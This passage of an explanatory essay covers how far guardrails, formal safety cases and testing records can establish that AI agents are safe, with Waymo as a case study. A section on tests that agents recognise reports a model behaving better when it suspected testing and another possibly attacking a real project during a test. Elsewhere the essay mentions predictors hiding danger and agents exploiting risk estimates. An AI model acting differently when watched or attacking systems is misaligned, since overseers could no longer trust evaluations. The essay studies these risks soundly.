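Neither result requires the agent to observe the state, which is an advantage under partial observability. Two theories that predict the same observations keep the same relative probability however much data arrives. A low enough α therefore keeps both in the agent's set, and the estimate comes from the more dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the theories "harm has occurred" and "the records show harm", which no data can separate while the records are accurate. If both stay in the set, and tampering with the records is harm under the first, the agent can avoid tampering from the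 start.

Both results also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among those considered. If the storage agent considers no theory involving court orders, every such theory has a starting probability of zero, so no positive α meets the condition. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial explanations could eventually replace complete theories and relax this requirement.

They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payoffs depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 possible theories. A payoff above a certain threshold made the machine explode. Each of the 10,000 games lasted at most 25 turns. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the method did about as well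 as the simple average.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The true theory was always among the 1,024 theories, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing. For real systems, computing the probabilities and searching for cautious theories remain unsolved problems. An agent might also learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

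### What LawZero had published by July 2026

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build such a predictor. In July 2026 it published a formal safety case for its design, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The predictor would estimate the probability of statements about the world. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Separate code would withhold an answer if releasing it seemed to increase the risk of harm too much.

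The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a predictor that hides danger:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Developers group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share of dangerous predictors in any group after training would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to sustain a harmful plan, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. It acknowledges that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large, but passing them would not prove that R is small.

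The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's own beliefs, not by what would really happen. If the data contain nothing about a court order, an ideal predictor could honestly rate the deletion as safe, and the theorem would still hold. The paper addresses deception by the predictor but excludes harm from honest mistakes, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

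LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. Patriquin's profile *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 LawZero's leaders still hoped to create a safe model.

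### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for releasing powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

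ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning. Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who later succeeded him as director, writes that £18 million moved to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

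ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase for systems that combine software with physical processes, although existing projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million of funding, on subjects including containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. An earlier team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The programme is still building its general toolkit and is due to end in late 2027.

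ARIA does not report a safety guarantee for an advanced agent in an open-ended environment. The programme now focuses on software, which suits formal proof better because it has written rules. Even here, ARIA (2026) describes the work as only reducing the openings that attackers find in computer systems, so that defenders can concentrate on the rest.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. People would then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model.

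## What can testing and operating records establish?

The assumptions behind a safety argument need checking against the world, usually by running the system and counting its failures. A long record without failures puts an upper bound on how often failures are likely to happen under the conditions it covers. It can show that a system handles common situations well. It is weak evidence about harms too rare to have happened yet, and no evidence about situations that never came up.

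### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of causing a disaster on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the one for which e^(−np) equals 0.05. This makes np equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so

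95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a million runs without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is three in a million. If the agent then carries out a billion runs, anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures would be consistent with its record.

The storage agent that deletes volumes by name alone has a 3.1% risk, and a record of 100 clean deletions would barely be enough to rule out a risk that high. Showing that an agent's risk is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean deletions.

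Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of running for t more hours without one. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. Applied to runs instead of hours, the same formula gives only about a 0.1% chance that a million clean runs will be followed by a billion more. When a single failure would be catastrophic, this chance matters more than the average failure rate.

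Both calculations assume that somebody would notice every failure. If the storage agent destroys backups and only one loss in ten is noticed, a million runs with no recorded failures are consistent with a rate of up to 30 failures per million, instead of three. In general, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ (n × s), where n is the number of runs and s is the chance that a failure would appear in the record. If nobody can detect a kind of harm, s is zero and the record can't be used to bound its rate.

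### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures.

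| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also too little to estimate a rate with any accuracy, so a proper test would take longer still.

Finding and fixing faults during the test does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000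 years of running.

AI agents are much easier to copy than flight computers. A developer who ran a million copies in simulation could complete ten billion hours in about 14 months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) acknowledges that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But other doubts, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted, limit what the tests can establish. Simulating the storage agent for ten billion hours would not reveal that the provider keeps backups on the same volume if the simulation keeps them somewhere else.

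### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars have the best public operating records of any AI system that acts among people. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

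That distance is the minimum because it assumes no deaths, and real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

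Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

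Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, while at the human rate they would have been in about 1,024. That difference is far too large to be chance. The comparison requires some adjustments, for example because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but an independent study supports it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not disclose their mileage.

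Waymo has driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but not without deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital.

At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

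The data on serious injuries are good indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars were in about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers, and whatever prevents serious injuries in ordinary traffic probably prevents many deaths too. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from one Arizona city. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But neither kind of evidence covers hazards that were absent from both Waymo's driving and the reconstructed crashes.

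### Common streets and rare closures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Repeated entries into work zones had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May, and the DMV called them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

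This does not contradict the crash statistics, which compare Waymo with human drivers only on surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for a different environment. Injury counts also leave out any car that enters a closure without hitting anyone, however close it came to the workers.

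A large operating record provides the most evidence about common hazards. Waymo notes that at millions of miles a week, its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. Evidence about these situations accumulates quickly. A road closure with an unusual layout might appear once in a million miles, or only after the company expands to a new kind of road.

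Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars contributed to a serious crash, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In November 2025, for example, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted it off. Staying still would have been right in the 2023 Cruise accident, where the car dragged a woman along the road, but here it prolonged the harm. Such cases are too rare to affect the overall injury rate much, so a low rate is weak evidence that the software handles them well.

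### When the next run differs from the last

The rule of three assumes that each future run is an independent draw from the same distribution as past runs. In an open-ended environment, this assumption can fail because conditions change, the agent changes, or many copies of the agent face the same new situation at once.

Suppose the storage agent works from January to November without an accident, but a billing job reads certain volumes only in December. The record then contains no trial of the agent while that job is running. A million more deletions before December would lower the calculated bound without adding any evidence about the billing job. Similarly, Waymo's main cities get hardly any snow, so neither its own figures nor the human ones show how it would compare in a snowstorm. Osogami's proposal to allow longer runs after a clean record has the same weakness, because each longer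 run is a condition that the record does not cover.

Developers also change the agent. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions because separating them by version would leave too few miles for each. The pooled data can show whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but not whether the next version is safe, so Waymo assesses each release separately.

An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. They also show that a developer's good record proves little about its next product. If n earlier products all met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of meeting it. After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of falling short.

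Copies of the same agent share the same blind spots. Suppose 1,000 copies of the storage agent each complete 1,000 clean runs in a year. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million runs. But suppose the main danger comes from the hosting provider, which changes how its delete command works every week, and each change causes either all 1,000 copies to fail or none. The year then contains only 52 independent trials, and the bound is about 6% per change.

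Something like this happened in Wuhan in April 2026, when the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly. Understanding AI reports that its cars stopped across the city, including on freeways, which seemed to cause several crashes. An average crash rate calculated the day before would not have shown that so many cars could fail together.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

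Aliasing makes hidden dangers hard to detect, but it can also help testers. If a test gives an agent exactly the same observations as a real job, the agent has no information it could use to behave differently, so the test is as informative as a real run.

Now suppose that the agent recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests could reveal a failure, so the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r)). For 3,000 clean tests, it is:

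| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound on failures in real use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | about 10% |
| 100% | None |

A tester rarely knows r. A model may suspect a test without writing this down, so counting explicit remarks can underestimate it.

The evidence from 2026 shows that models' ability to recognize tests is a practical problem, but not how much this recognition changes what they do. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, but this may be partly because it suspected more often that it was being tested.

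An agent can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested, as may have happened when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real project during its test. Bad behaviour in a test may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use, unless the agent also mistakes real use for a test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying records of real work. But once the agent does something the original worker did not do, a simulator has to invent the response, which may reveal that the situation is a test.

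### What a safety case does with the remaining doubt

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the distance a car has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it is driven. A more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

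A safety case gives the reasons for such confidence. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with one main claim divided into smaller ones and evidence for each. Waymo's main claim is that its driving involves no unreasonable risk. The company lists possible hazards, sets criteria for accepting each one, and checks the evidence before it deploys a system. After deployment, the crash record provides a check on whether this process works.

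The storage company might claim that its agent will destroy production data in fewer than one in 100,000 deletions. The argument could rest on five supporting claims:

- The lock prevents new connections to a volume during deletion.
- Engineers can restore data from the second provider.
- The test cases resemble the agent's real work.
- The agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use.
- Somebody would notice if data disappeared.

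The company can test the lock and the backups directly, but its confidence in the other three claims depends partly on judgment. If the company is 95% confident in each of the five claims, it can be at least 75% confident that all of them are true, however the doubts are related. Ten million more test runs would hardly raise this figure if the main doubt is whether the tests resemble real work.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend stating such doubts as probabilities, so that every claim about a failure rate has a confidence level. A regulator can then decide whether to ask for more tests, better backups or a different argument. But the probabilities are also uncertain, and a long document can make weak judgments look precise. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are extremely improbable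 often turn out to be wrong, for reasons other than wrongdoing.

A safety case can also use evidence that a component has no relevant faults. If engineers are 90% confident that a small program always blocks deletions when no second backup exists, they can be at least 90% confident that it will let no such deletion through in a billion runs. A component with a failure rate of one in a million would almost certainly fail at least once in that many runs. This argument suits a simple filter much better than a large language model, and it still depends on the filter receiving correct information about the backups.

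If doubt remains, the company can narrow its claim, for example by letting the agent delete only volumes created for tests. California's DMV similarly restricted Waymo's freeway driving but let it continue on city streets. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. This approach works for road traffic because even a terrible crash leaves people able to learn from it.

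Littlewood and Strigini add that society can accept a less demanding safety requirement, at least early in a system's life. They want this to be an open political decision about acceptable risk, not a conclusion engineers reach by overstating the evidence. If the evidence cannot rule out a catastrophic failure, their other option is not to deploy the system.
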